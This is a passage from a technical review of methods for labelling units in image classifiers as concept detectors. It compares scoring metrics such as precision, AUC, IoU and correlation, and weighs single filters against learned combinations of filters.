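Gale and colleagues also tested units that others had labelled with Network Dissection. They took the unit with the highest overlap score for "bus" in each of three networks and looked at its activations on ImageNet, which has three bus classes: school bus, trolleybus and minibus.

| Network | Trained on | Precision in top images | Mean activation, buses | Mean activation, other images | Index |
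|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet | Places-365 | 0.27 | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16 | Places-365 | 0.53 | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 |

All three units respond more to buses on average, but none reaches the precision of 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues required. Gale and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify calling them bus detectors. Only three of the 1,000 classes are buses, so a random set of images would contain about 0.3% buses. The second and third units' precision is roughly 90 and 180 times that level, but the first unit's top images included no buses.

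One objection is that whole-image labels are a poor test of what a unit responds to, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, for its main object. If the unit fires on a bus in the background of a street scene labelled "traffic light", the test counts this as a false alarm. Network Dissection avoids this error because its labels mark the pixels of every labelled object in the scene.

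The problem is worse for parts. If wheels appeared in every image of 40 equally sized ImageNet classes and in no other classes, a unit that detected wheels perfectly would have a recall of 1 for "minibus", a false alarm rate of 39/999 and an informedness of 0.96. But its precision would be only 1/40, because 39 of every 40 firings would be on cars, bicycles and other things with wheels. These scores resemble those of the monarch units. High informedness with very low precision could therefore mean either that a unit detects one class unreliably or that it is an excellent detector of something many classes share.

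Gale and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest that fc6.1199 responds to unknown features that are more frequent in monarchs than in other classes. Monarchs probably also show those features most strongly, since they fill nearly all of the unit's top 60 images.

The objection does not justify the label "bus". Network Dissection gave the units that name, so it is fair to check whether they respond mainly to buses. Unlabelled buses are also unlikely to account for every top image of the first unit. But the objection weakens the paper's broader claim that networks trained to classify images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, because a test based on object classes can miss a good wheel detector. Finding out what the bus units detect would require labelling the regions that activate them, including parts such as wheels and windows.

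### How strict should the word be?

The strictest standard comes from research on "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that respond to one familiar thing and nothing else. Bowers and colleagues reported such units in small recurrent networks, where every word containing a particular letter activated the unit more than any word without it. Gale and colleagues found nothing comparable in AlexNet's hidden layers. But only about 10% of AlexNet's output units met this standard, even after softmax, so it would exclude most of the units trained to recognise a class.

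At the other extreme, a unit can pass the top-60 test while missing 95% of monarchs. Gale and colleagues suggest a more sensible intermediate standard, which requires recall and precision to both be above 0.5 at the same threshold. However, their scores cover recall at precisions of 1.00 and 0.95, and the threshold with the best informedness, where precision is very low. None of them directly measures whether a unit meets this standard at a threshold in between.

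Whether a unit passes also depends on the dataset. At the illustrative rates, the monarch unit easily meets the standard when half of the images are monarchs, but it falls far short on ImageNet at the same threshold. Anyone who claims that a unit is a detector should therefore report the concept's base rate in the test data.

In favour of a strict standard, most people who hear "monarch detector" will assume that a firing means there is a monarch in the picture. At the threshold with the best informedness, they would be wrong about 98 times out of 100 on ImageNet. In favour of a looser one, the later layers of a network don't have to rely on any single unit. The base-rate formula can also be written in terms of odds:

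odds of the concept after a firing = odds before × R/F

With R = 0.90 and F = 0.08, one firing raises the odds of a monarch about 11-fold, from 1 in 580 to about 1 in 52. If three such units made independent errors and all three fired, the chance of a monarch would be about 71%, although all three would fire on only 73% of monarchs. Real units often make the same errors, so the gain would usually be smaller. Even so, a unit whose firings are nearly always false positives can be useful in combination with others.

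## Testing the metrics by altering the labels

A unit can count as a part detector under one score but not under another, so the scores themselves need testing. Oikarinen and colleagues took units with labels that fit, deliberately made the labels worse, and checked whether each score went down.

They begin with the unit mentioned earlier that fires on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals. With the unit as the detector, four candidate labels score as follows:

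| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a neuron that detects pets, precision is as high for the label "animal", which is too broad, as it is for "pet". Recall is as high for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other labels. For a wheel filter, the equivalent wrong labels would be "vehicle" (too broad) and "bicycle wheel" (too narrow).

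### Two ways to spoil a label

The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by removing the label, with a probability of one half, from each image that has it. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by adding the label to randomly chosen images until about twice as many have it. A sound score should fall in both tests.

Here is what happens to the imaginary wheel filter, which fires on 60 of 100 wheel images and 20 of 900 others:

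| Score | Correct labels | Half of the labels deleted | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Doubling the labels raises precision slightly, because about two of the 20 false alarms happen to receive a label and become hits. Removing half of the labels leaves recall unchanged, because the filter still fires on 60% of the images that keep a label.

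Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted a fall only if it was larger than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in both tests. It had to do this for real units, averaged over eight sets from vision and language models, and also for simulated units that match their concept perfectly. The real units included output units, hidden units and linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations.

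### Results for 18 scores

The two percentages in the table are the shares of real units whose score fell. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below, in which 1 is a perfect result.

| Score, with the unit as detector | Name in the paper, if different | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict | Units of known function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | | 99% | 100% | Pass | 0.88 |
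| Cosine similarity | | 99% | 99% | Pass | 0.87 |
| AUPRC, roles reversed | AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Pass | 0.84 |
| F1 | | 94% | 100% | Pass | 0.81 |
| IoU | | 94% | 100% | Pass | 0.81 |
| Average precision | Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | Borderline | 0.69 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | | 96% | 59% | Borderline | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | Fail | 0.81 |
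| Balanced accuracy, roles reversed | Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Fail | 0.80 |
| Recall | Precision | 46% | 100% | Fail | 0.80 |
| AUC, roles reversed | AUC | 95% | 59% | Fail | 0.77 |
| AUC | Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | Fail | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | | 24% | 70% | Fail | 0.72 |
| Mean activation difference | | 60% | 99% | Fail | 0.70 |
| Precision | Recall | 99% | 0% | Fail | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random sample | | 88% | 60% | Fail | 0.66 |
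| Spearman correlation, top-and-random sample | | 80% | 60% | Fail | 0.34 |
| Spearman correlation | | 64% | 49% | Fail | 0.09 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the activations and the labels rise and fall together. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages, and Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values. Weighted pointwise mutual information gives a higher score to a label that is likely when the unit fires and a lower score to one that is common everywhere.

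The 46% for recall is what chance would produce, because random deletion leaves recall unchanged on average, with slight drops for about half of the units and slight rises for the others. Informedness is not in the table, but it is balanced accuracy on a different scale, so it fails too. The airplane unit's 85.6% balanced accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether "airplane" is too narrow a label for it.

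The success of F1 and IoU is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The averages obscure a weaker result for the output units of a network trained on scenes, where both scores fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. And for hidden units, whose function is unknown, Oikarinen and colleagues took the label with the highest IoU as the correct one, which gives IoU an advantage.

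Random changes to the labels are also cruder than the mistakes people make. A wheel filter's false alarms are more likely to fall on cars than on random images, so "car" is harder to reject than a "wheel" label doubled in size by adding random images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on a vision transformer, replacing labels with broader and narrower categories, such as "animal" for "dog". F1, IoU and correlation still fell for at least 91% of units, and precision still never fell when the label became broader. Some of the metrics that had failed the random tests did better, but none reached 90% in both tests.

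### Why rarity causes most of the failures

Precision and recall each fail one test however common the concept is. Most of the other failures happen only when it is rare. The simulated units show this clearly, because the only thing that varies between them is how often the concept appears. These are the falls in the missing-labels test:

| Base rate | IoU | Pearson correlation | Accuracy | AUC | Mean activation difference |
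|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Take a unit that fires on exactly the images with the concept, a share b of the total. After the deletion, half of its firings count as false alarms. They make up b/2 of all images, but the images without a label make up 1 − b/2, so the false alarm rate is only

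F = (b/2) / (1 − b/2) = b / (2 − b)

Recall is still 1, so AUC for this on-off unit falls by F/2, which is about b/4 when b is small. At a base rate of 0.1%, half of the unit's firings are wrong, yet AUC falls by only 0.00025. Accuracy has a similar weakness because it counts correct rejections, which make up nearly all of the images.

The mean activation difference barely changes because a random half of the labelled images has the same average activation as the whole. Correlation avoids this problem by taking the base rate into account:

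correlation = (mean with the concept − mean without it) × √(b(1 − b)) / standard deviation of the activations

Deleting half of the labels halves b, which multiplies the correlation for a rare concept by about √0.5, or 0.71.

One defence of AUC is that it does fall, but by less than the required 0.001. AUC fell by the required amount for 21% of the output units of a vision transformer. The share was 78% when the requirement was lowered to 0.0001 and 4% when it was raised to 0.01. Oikarinen and colleagues answer that lowering the requirement only moves the problem to rarer concepts, whereas the falls in F1 and IoU for a perfect unit do not shrink as concepts get rarer. Their answer is convincing for labelling units in practice, where a few mislabelled images could easily outweigh a difference of 0.0003.

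### Units whose function is known

A sound score must pass both tests, but passing them doesn't prove that it is sound. In the second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used units with known functions, such as the output unit a network has learned to activate for "goldfinch". They scored every unit against every label, ranked all the pairs by score, and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve for identifying the correct pairs. They repeated this in ten settings.

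Correlation had the highest average, at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 and IoU, which always give the same ranking, tied at 0.81. Precision, which most tests with top images use, reached only 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that scores based on the full range of activations did better because a threshold discards information and no single threshold suits every unit.

Cosine similarity has a flaw that this ranking does not show. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.04 in the paper's table when 1 was added to every activation of a set of units trained to recognise bird features. No other metric's score changed. The next layer of a network can cancel out such a constant, so it should not affect what a unit counts as detecting. The paper recommends Pearson correlation instead.

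The candidate labels matter as much as the choice of score. With human labels for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, most of the scores were above 0.99. When Oikarinen and colleagues added units and labels for about 400 broader categories, correlation scored 0.94, F1 0.88 and AUC 0.81, but precision dropped to 0.08. A Labrador unit fires almost only on animals, so precision cannot rule out "animal" as its label.

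These results come mainly from output units, with some from other units trained to match a given concept. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden units may behave differently, and nobody trained the wheel filter to detect wheels. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence about part detectors than the two label tests, which metrics fail largely for arithmetic reasons.

### Which average precision passes?

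The AUPRC that passes is not the average precision (AP) used in studies of parts. According to the paper's appendix, it treats the unit's firings as the truth and the label as the prediction, and takes its thresholds from the label's values. A yes-or-no label offers only one useful threshold, so the area reduces to

AUPRC = precision × recall + (1 − precision) × share of images on which the unit fires

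where precision and recall again treat the unit as the detector. For the wheel filter this is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.47. It is essentially the product of precision and recall at one activation threshold, which makes it a closer relative of F1 than of AP.

The paper calls ordinary AP "inverse AUPRC". It passes on real units. Among the simulated units, it fails only at a base rate of 49.9%, where doubling the labels labels nearly every image, so any ranking has an AP close to 1. This failure lowers its average for simulated units to 89.5%, just under the pass mark.

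AP's 0.69 in the second experiment is an average of very different results. On the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which are equally common, it scored 0.9999, the best of all the scores. With the broader categories added, it scored 0.11.

The likely reason is that the chance level of AP equals the base rate. Suppose a unit perfectly detects one kind of bird, shown in 10 of 1,000 images, and responds to nothing else. If 400 of the images show animals, the unit's AP for "animal" is about 0.44, even though it doesn't respond to 390 of them, while its F1 is 0.05. Ranked by AP, this wrong label would place above a correct label for another unit with an AP of 0.40.

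This result hardly affects how Agrawal and colleagues and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues chose their best filters, because they compared filters on the same class or part, so the base rate was the same for every filter. It matters more when someone uses AP to choose between labels for one filter, or applies one threshold to many parts, as in the count of 34 parts with an AP above 30%. Large parts are easier to hit by luck, so 30% is easier to reach for a cow's torso than for its ear. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whole images and pieces of text, not boxes, so the size of this effect in part studies is unknown.

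### Sampling half of the images from the top

Labelling a whole dataset is expensive, so some researchers score a unit on a small sample, with half the inputs taken from those that activate it most strongly and half chosen at random. Bills and colleagues used this sampling in 2023 for units in language models. Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Correlation had been the best score on full data, but with this sampling it failed the extra-labels test. Its result on units of known function fell from 0.88 to 0.66.

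The score fails this test because the random half of its sample, 25 images, is almost always too small to reveal that a label is too broad. If a concept appears in 0.1% of images, doubling its labels adds a label to another 0.1%. The chance that any of 25 random images receives one is 1 − 0.999²⁵, or about 2.5%. In the simulations, the score fell in 2.7% of runs. The score therefore behaves much like precision among the top images.

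Oversampling strong activations is harmless if the calculation corrects for it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with human raters through importance sampling, which shows them the most informative images more often and then weights their answers to undo the imbalance. The paper reports that this costs about 30 times less than uniform sampling and still estimates how well a label describes the unit's activations on all images. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to judge units by their top images alone.

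### Labels chosen by AUC

Some methods choose labels using the scores that fail these tests. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which gives a unit the label with the highest AUC. The method reduces a filter's activation map to one number per image, usually the average. It can also combine labels with "and", "or" and "not".

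Bykov and colleagues chose AUC because it needs image-level labels but no outlines, works for any unit with a single output, and takes less computing time than pixel overlap. It also has a standard significance test, which they wanted because Network Dissection's small IoU scores could be due to chance.

A significant AUC shows that a unit's activation is related to a concept, but the relation can be very weak. The test used 50,000 ImageNet images, 50 from each class. With 50 images of a concept, any AUC above about 0.58 is significant at the 5% level under the usual approximation. With 5,000 images of a broader category, about 0.51 is enough. INVERT also picks the best of 1,473 labels, which makes a significant result by chance more likely.

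INVERT found the correct class for 73% to 87% of the output units in three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The comparison puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage because an output unit has one value for the whole image, so there is no map to compare with an outline. The methods were nearly equal on two networks that label individual pixels, where INVERT scored 99% and 95% and Network Dissection scored 95% on both.

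Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that AUC ignores how rare a concept is and often leads to narrow labels. For one ResNet-18 unit, a label covering recreational vehicles, trailer trucks and garbage trucks had an AUC of 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of images. When they required a label to cover at least 1% of images, the method chose a broader description of motor vehicles and public transport, and AUC fell to 0.82. This minimum excludes the narrowest labels, but the researcher has to decide how broad a label should be, which the score was supposed to determine.

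They also compared INVERT's labels with those of Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. In the network's last block of layers, INVERT's labels had an average AUC of 0.90 and an average IoU of 0.006, while Network Dissection's had an AUC of 0.84 and an IoU of 0.058. Each method does better on the score it maximises, but INVERT's gain of 0.06 in AUC comes with an IoU almost 90% lower.

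A unit's highest AUC also depends on which labels are available. INVERT labelled one ResNet-18 unit "African chameleon", but after Bykov and colleagues added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the best label became "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

### Scoring with generated images

A label such as "car door handle" may have no labelled images at all. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, solve this by generating them. They also wanted an alternative to judging labels by top images. The procedure is:

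1. Give the label to a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures, 50 per label in their main tests.
2. Record the unit's activations on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Calculate the AUC for separating the two sets, and the difference between their mean activations divided by the standard deviation of the control set.

One check used output units with known classes in four networks. The correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, while random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The units responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. The AUC scores show that the method can reject a completely wrong label, which is much easier than rejecting one that is slightly too narrow.

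Kopf and colleagues then compared methods for labelling hidden units. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, labels from INVERT had an average AUC of 0.96 and those from CLIP-Dissect 0.95. MILAN, which writes free descriptions, scored 0.44. They warn that the test may favour INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC. MILAN may score low because some of its labels, such as "white areas", are hard to turn into a picture.

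Oikarinen and colleagues object that this design has missing labels built in. Every generated picture counts as showing the concept, and every control photograph counts as lacking it, even if it does show it. Suppose a filter fires equally on all wheels, and 1% of the control photographs contain one. The filter responds more strongly to generated pictures of wheels than to the 99% of control photographs without a wheel, and equally to the rest, which gives an AUC of about 0.995. Generated pictures of bicycle wheels give the same AUC, so the test cannot show that "bicycle wheel" is too narrow a description of the filter.

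Switching to F1 would not fix this, because the wrongly labelled control photographs would count as false alarms. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having another model check the control photographs for the concept. Alternatively, one could estimate recall from generated pictures and precision from human judgements of top images, then calculate F1 from the two. They also tried taking the harmonic mean of AUC and its role-reversed version. This combination passed both tests on simulated units, though they regard this as an early result.

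Researchers still use the original scores. *LINE* (2026) describes the same procedure, with the same AUC and mean activation difference, as its benchmark. *LINE* also generates pictures while searching for labels, so the labelling and the scoring could contain the same error if their image generators depict a word wrongly in the same way. For object parts, generated pictures also have the usual weakness of whole-image scores, since a picture of a wheel may well include the car.

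## Comparing the best single filter with combinations of filters

All of these scores need only one number per image, box or pixel. A weighted sum of 20 filters is also one number, so researchers can score it in the same way as the imaginary wheel filter. Oikarinen and colleagues count such sums as units alongside neurons and channels. If a combination scores much better than the best single filter, the layer's information about wheels is probably spread over several filters, and the best single filter understates how much the layer contains. But someone has to choose the combination, usually with the help of labels, and a flexible enough combination can fit almost any labels.

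### How many filters does a class need?

*Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* made this comparison for whole objects, using the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Agrawal et al. took boxes around objects of 20 classes and reduced each filter's activation map to its highest value, which gave 256 numbers per box. They computed each filter's AP for each class and found that only a few classes had a strong single filter.

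To find out how many filters the other classes need, they used this procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier for the class on all 256 numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.
2. Rank the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign.
3. Keep only the top few filters and train a new classifier on them.
4. Add more filters and record performance as a share of what all 256 achieve.

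These are some of the results for the network trained only on ImageNet:

| Class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bottle | 10 | 35 |
| Sheep | 20 | 50 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

Agrawal and colleagues summarise the 90% results as around 30 to 40 filters for most classes. That is slightly low for this network, where eight classes are in that range and nine need more. It better describes the network after fine-tuning for object detection, where 11 of the 20 classes are in the range.

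The procedure may overstate the number of filters needed, because the filters with the largest weights are not always the best set. If two filters respond almost identically, the classifier can divide the weight between them, and both will rank lower than either would alone. A filter with small activations also needs a larger weight to have the same effect.

The 50% column is weaker evidence, especially for people, the most common class in the PASCAL photographs. If 40% of the boxes show people and the full classifier has an AP of 0.80, a filter that responds no differently to people than to other objects has an AP of about 0.40, which is half that of the full classifier.

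The number of units needed also depends on the layer. In fc7, the last layer before the output, a single unit was enough to reach half of the full performance for 18 of the 20 classes after fine-tuning, and half of the classes reached 90% with seven units or fewer. This layer feeds directly into output units trained for these classes. Parts such as wheels and ears have no output units of their own, so there is less reason to expect that a few units would be enough to detect them.

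Using only the highest value in each map also discards location. In the same paper, this hardly affected image classification, but it reduced mean AP for object detection from 47.6% to 25.4%. The filter counts therefore apply to recognising an object in a box, which is easier than finding a part within it.

### Searching for filters that complement each other

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues kept the location information. They turned each filter's peaks into boxes, as described earlier, and pooled the boxes of several filters, using each box's activation as its confidence. The best combination is the set of filters whose pooled boxes have the highest AP.

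With 256 filters there are about 10⁷⁷ possible sets, far too many to try. They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 200 random sets of about five filters each. In every round, it favours the sets with the highest AP, mixes their members to form new sets, and adds or removes some filters at random. After 100 rounds, it had found combinations with these results for layer 5 of AlexNet:

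| Filters used for each part | Mean AP over 105 parts |
|---|---|
| Best single filter | 19.0% |
| Combination found by the search (about 19 filters on average) | 24.2% |
| Same number of filters, chosen for their individual AP | 18.8% |
| All 256 filters | 9.2% |

A small example shows why the individually best filters make a poor team. Suppose there are four wheels and three filters, whose boxes are listed here with their activations:

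| Filter | Boxes | AP alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wheel 1 (9), wheel 2 (7), false alarm (3) | 0.50 |
| B | Wheel 3 (8), false alarm (5), false alarm (2) | 0.25 |
| C | Wheel 1 (8.5), false alarm (7.5), wheel 2 (6) | 0.42 |

Filters A and C have the highest individual scores, but they find the same two wheels. Even without duplicate boxes, adding C to A only puts a false alarm above wheel 2, and AP falls from 0.50 to (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. Filter B has the lowest individual score but finds a wheel that A misses. A and B together have three hits before their first false alarm, so their AP is 3/4 = 0.75. With all three filters, AP drops to 0.69.

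The real search also tended to select complementary filters. When it selected n filters, on average 57% of them were not among the n best individual filters. For car doors, bicycle wheels and dog heads, the combinations found up to 80% of the instances. Using all 256 filters worked so poorly because most of them have little to do with any given part and mainly add false alarms.

The gain varied a lot between parts:

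| Part | AP of best filter | Gain from combination | Filters chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow head | 24.6% | 17.1 points | 34 |
| Aeroplane body | 29.3% | 17.0 | 49 |
| Horse leg | 23.4% | 9.6 | 14 |
| Bicycle wheel | 57.1% | 6.1 | 16 |
| Cat ear | 17.5% | 2.8 | 10 |
| Person head | 58.2% | 0.0 | 1 |

For people's heads, the search kept just one filter, with an AP of 58.2%. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, so the other filters must have added too few new heads to make up for their false alarms. This is probably because one filter already covers most of the ways a person's head appears in these photographs, while aeroplane bodies and cow heads vary in ways that different filters detect.

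The search can select more filters than necessary, because it has no penalty for including extra ones. For cow torsos in layer 2, it chose 45 filters that together did no better than the best single filter. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also repeated the search ten times for car wheels. AP was almost identical each time, at about 39.4%, although the number of filters varied around an average of 16. Several different sets of filters can evidently detect wheels equally well.

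The main weakness of the comparison is that the combinations were chosen and scored on the same images. This also favours the best single filter, but that filter was chosen from only 256 candidates. The search could try up to 20,000 sets for each part, so it had many more chances to find one that happened to suit these images. Some of the average gain of 5.2 points is therefore probably luck. The 18.8% baseline uses the same number of filters but does not correct for this, because it involves no comparable search. Scoring the chosen sets on new images would show how much of the gain is real.

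### Learning a weight for each filter

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did use separate images for choosing and scoring. They also replaced the all-or-nothing choice of filters with learned weights. For each concept in Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection, the combination gives every pixel p a value

M(p) = σ( Σ wₖ · [aₖ(p) > Tₖ] )

The square bracket is 1 if filter k is above its Network Dissection threshold at that pixel and 0 otherwise. The filter's learned weight is wₖ, and σ maps the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. The combination marks the pixel if M(p) is above 0.5, which happens when the weights of the active filters add up to more than zero.

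Unlike pooling boxes, this method allows negative weights. If a wheel filter also fires on faces, a face filter with a negative weight can cancel those false detections.

#### The loss and its side effect

To find the weights, Fong and Vedaldi minimised a loss, a number that measures how badly the marked pixels fit the labels. In the form they print, and apart from a constant factor, it is

loss = −Σ [ α · L · M + (1 − α) · (1 − L) · (1 − M) ]

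where L is 1 for pixels on the concept and 0 for others, and α is the average share of the image outside the concept. (They call it a cross-entropy loss, which would normally contain logarithms of M and 1 − M.) For a part that covers 1% of the pixels, α is 0.99, so a mistake on a part pixel costs 99 times as much as a mistake elsewhere. Without this correction, a combination that marked nothing would be right for 99% of the pixels.

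The correction makes the part and the rest of the image equally important in total, so training in effect rewards balanced accuracy. But the final score is IoU, and the two can disagree badly for small parts. These invented results are for a part that covers 1% of the pixels:

| | Recall | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned combination | 0.90 | 0.050 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
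| Single filter | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Training would favour the combination, although the single filter has the higher IoU.

#### Results for segmentation

Fong and Vedaldi compared the best single filter with a learned combination of filters for the 682 concepts with labelled pixels. On average, the combination had a higher IoU in every layer of AlexNet. The improvement was about two- to fourfold across networks trained with human labels, and five- to sixfold for networks trained without them, for example by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame.

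Although combinations did better on average, they did not do better for every concept. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination matched or beat the best filter for 75.7% of concepts and did worse for the remaining 166 or so. Fong and Vedaldi found that these concepts either had few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, or covered less than 1% of the image on average. They attribute the failures to overfitting and to unstable training with the size-weighted loss. The mismatch between the loss and IoU may also have contributed.

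They then limited the combination to the filters with the largest weights, as Agrawal and colleagues had done. Performance peaked at eight filters for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For parts, it fell when they added more than eight. In principle, a larger combination can always match a smaller one on the training images by giving the extra filters a weight of zero. The decline for parts must therefore come from how the weights were trained or from overfitting, not from a lack of information in the extra filters.

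Some of the gain over single filters probably comes from the fixed threshold. Suppose wheels cover 10% of the pixels in images with wheels, and the wheel filter fires on only 2%. Its IoU cannot be higher than 0.20, even if every active pixel is on a wheel. Five filters that fire on different parts of the wheel could cover it completely, but lowering the threshold of one good filter might have a similar effect. Fong and Vedaldi report that the best filters for "dog" and "train" had an IoU of zero on many images that showed the concept, often because no activation was above the threshold.

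The scores also call for caution because Fong and Vedaldi trained and scored each segmentation only on images that contained the concept. A filter or combination that also responded to faces in photographs without wheels would not get a lower score for "wheel". The learned weights for "wheel" were also very similar to those for "bicycle", with a cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means the weights are in the same proportions. A combination with a higher score for wheels may therefore be responding partly to the rest of the bicycle.

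#### Results for classification

A second test avoids the threshold problem. Fong and Vedaldi averaged each filter's activation over its map and trained a classifier on these averages to decide whether an image contained the concept. Even a classifier that used only one filter learned its own weight and cut-off. They scored the classifiers on equal numbers of images with and without the concept, so the results do not show how precise a classifier would be when the concept is rare.

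The combination matched or beat the best single filter for 88.1% of the 1,189 concepts in the last convolutional layer. Performance levelled off by about 50 filters for most types of concept, but at about 15 for scenes. This test is fairer to the single filter than the segmentation test, so it is better evidence that combinations carry extra information. It does not show that combinations find parts more accurately, because averaging over the map discards location.

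Single-filter scores are still useful despite both results. For 82% of the concepts in the last layer, filters with a higher IoU on their own also tended to receive larger positive weights. Fong and Vedaldi suggest dividing the single filter's IoU by that of the full combination to measure how much the filter contributes. If the wheel filter scores 0.20 and the combination scores 0.40, the ratio is 0.5.

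### What a random rotation removes

If combinations often do better than single filters, any mixture of filters may be just as easy to name as a single one. Szegedy and colleagues had claimed something similar, reporting no difference between individual units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues tested this claim on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes.

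They treated the 256 activations at each position as a point in a space with 256 dimensions and rotated the space at random. Each new unit is then a weighted sum of all 256 filters. With just two filters, one for wheels and one for grass, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

r₁ = (wheel + grass) / √2

r₂ = (grass − wheel) / √2

The new unit r₁ responds to both wheels and grass, so neither label fits it well. But the rotation has not destroyed any information, because the old wheel filter can be recovered exactly:

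wheel = (r₁ − r₂) / √2

The same holds for 256 filters. If the next layer first reverses the rotation, the network gives exactly the same outputs as before.

When Bau and colleagues scored the rotated units with Network Dissection, they found 80% fewer unique detectors, meaning distinct concepts matched by at least one unit. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the rotation grew. This is strong evidence against the claim that single units are no easier to name than random combinations, at least in this layer. The rotation reduced the number of detectors without changing how well the layer separates images, so a layer's ability to separate images is a poor guide to whether its units can be named.

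A likely reason the original filters are special is that the network replaces negative totals with zero for each filter separately, which treats the filters differently from other directions in the space. The experiment measures only how many units match Broden's labels with an IoU above 0.04, so it has the weaknesses of that cut-off.

#### Why learned combinations can still do better

The rotation shows that single filters are better than a typical combination. Fong and Vedaldi show that they are often worse than the best combination for a particular concept. Both can be true because training with labels optimizes a combination for the concept, while a random rotation produces arbitrary ones.

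In the two-filter example, neither r₁ nor r₂ is a good wheel detector, but a classifier trained on both can recover the wheel filter by giving them weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2. In general, rotating the inputs of a linear classifier doesn't change its best possible accuracy, because every combination of the original filters has an equivalent combination of the rotated ones.

Randomly rotating the filters would change how many units a combination needs. With 256 filters, the original wheel filter would be spread over nearly all of the new units, with a typical weight of about 1/16 on each. Eight of the network's own filters are enough for the best average result on parts, which suggests that these filters are a useful starting point, even if one is rarely enough.

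A rotation can also be chosen to make a layer easier to interpret. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) rotate a layer's activations and then reverse the rotation, so the network's output stays the same. They learn the rotation without part labels, by looking for groups of directions that contribute as much as possible to the output. In their example of a VGG-16 network that recognises a basketball scene, four such groups correspond to the court, the players' outfits, the faces and the ball. One image is weak evidence that the groups match those names in general, but it shows how different a learned rotation can be from a random one.

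### Conditions for a fair comparison

The studies so far suggest four conditions for comparing one filter with several.

Researchers should choose the filter, the weights and the number of filters before the final scoring. If they try several numbers of filters and report the one that scores highest on the validation images, they have used those images for selection and need a third set of images for the final score.

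If the combination is trained to fit the labels, the labels should also be used to tune the single filter's detector, including its threshold. Net2Vec does this in its classification test but not in its segmentation test.

A study that combines eight filters with learned weights should compare them with the eight best individual filters and with eight chosen at random. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the gain comes from choosing the filters well or just from using more of them. The number of filters to choose from should also be the same in each case.

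With 256 weights and 200 training images, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any set of labels on those images, even random ones. Testing on held-out images reveals this overfitting, but it doesn't show whether the network has learned anything about wheels. Even an untrained network's filters respond to colours and edges, which carry information about grass, sky and sometimes wheels, and a classifier could use that information on new images. Training the same classifier on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score it can reach this way.

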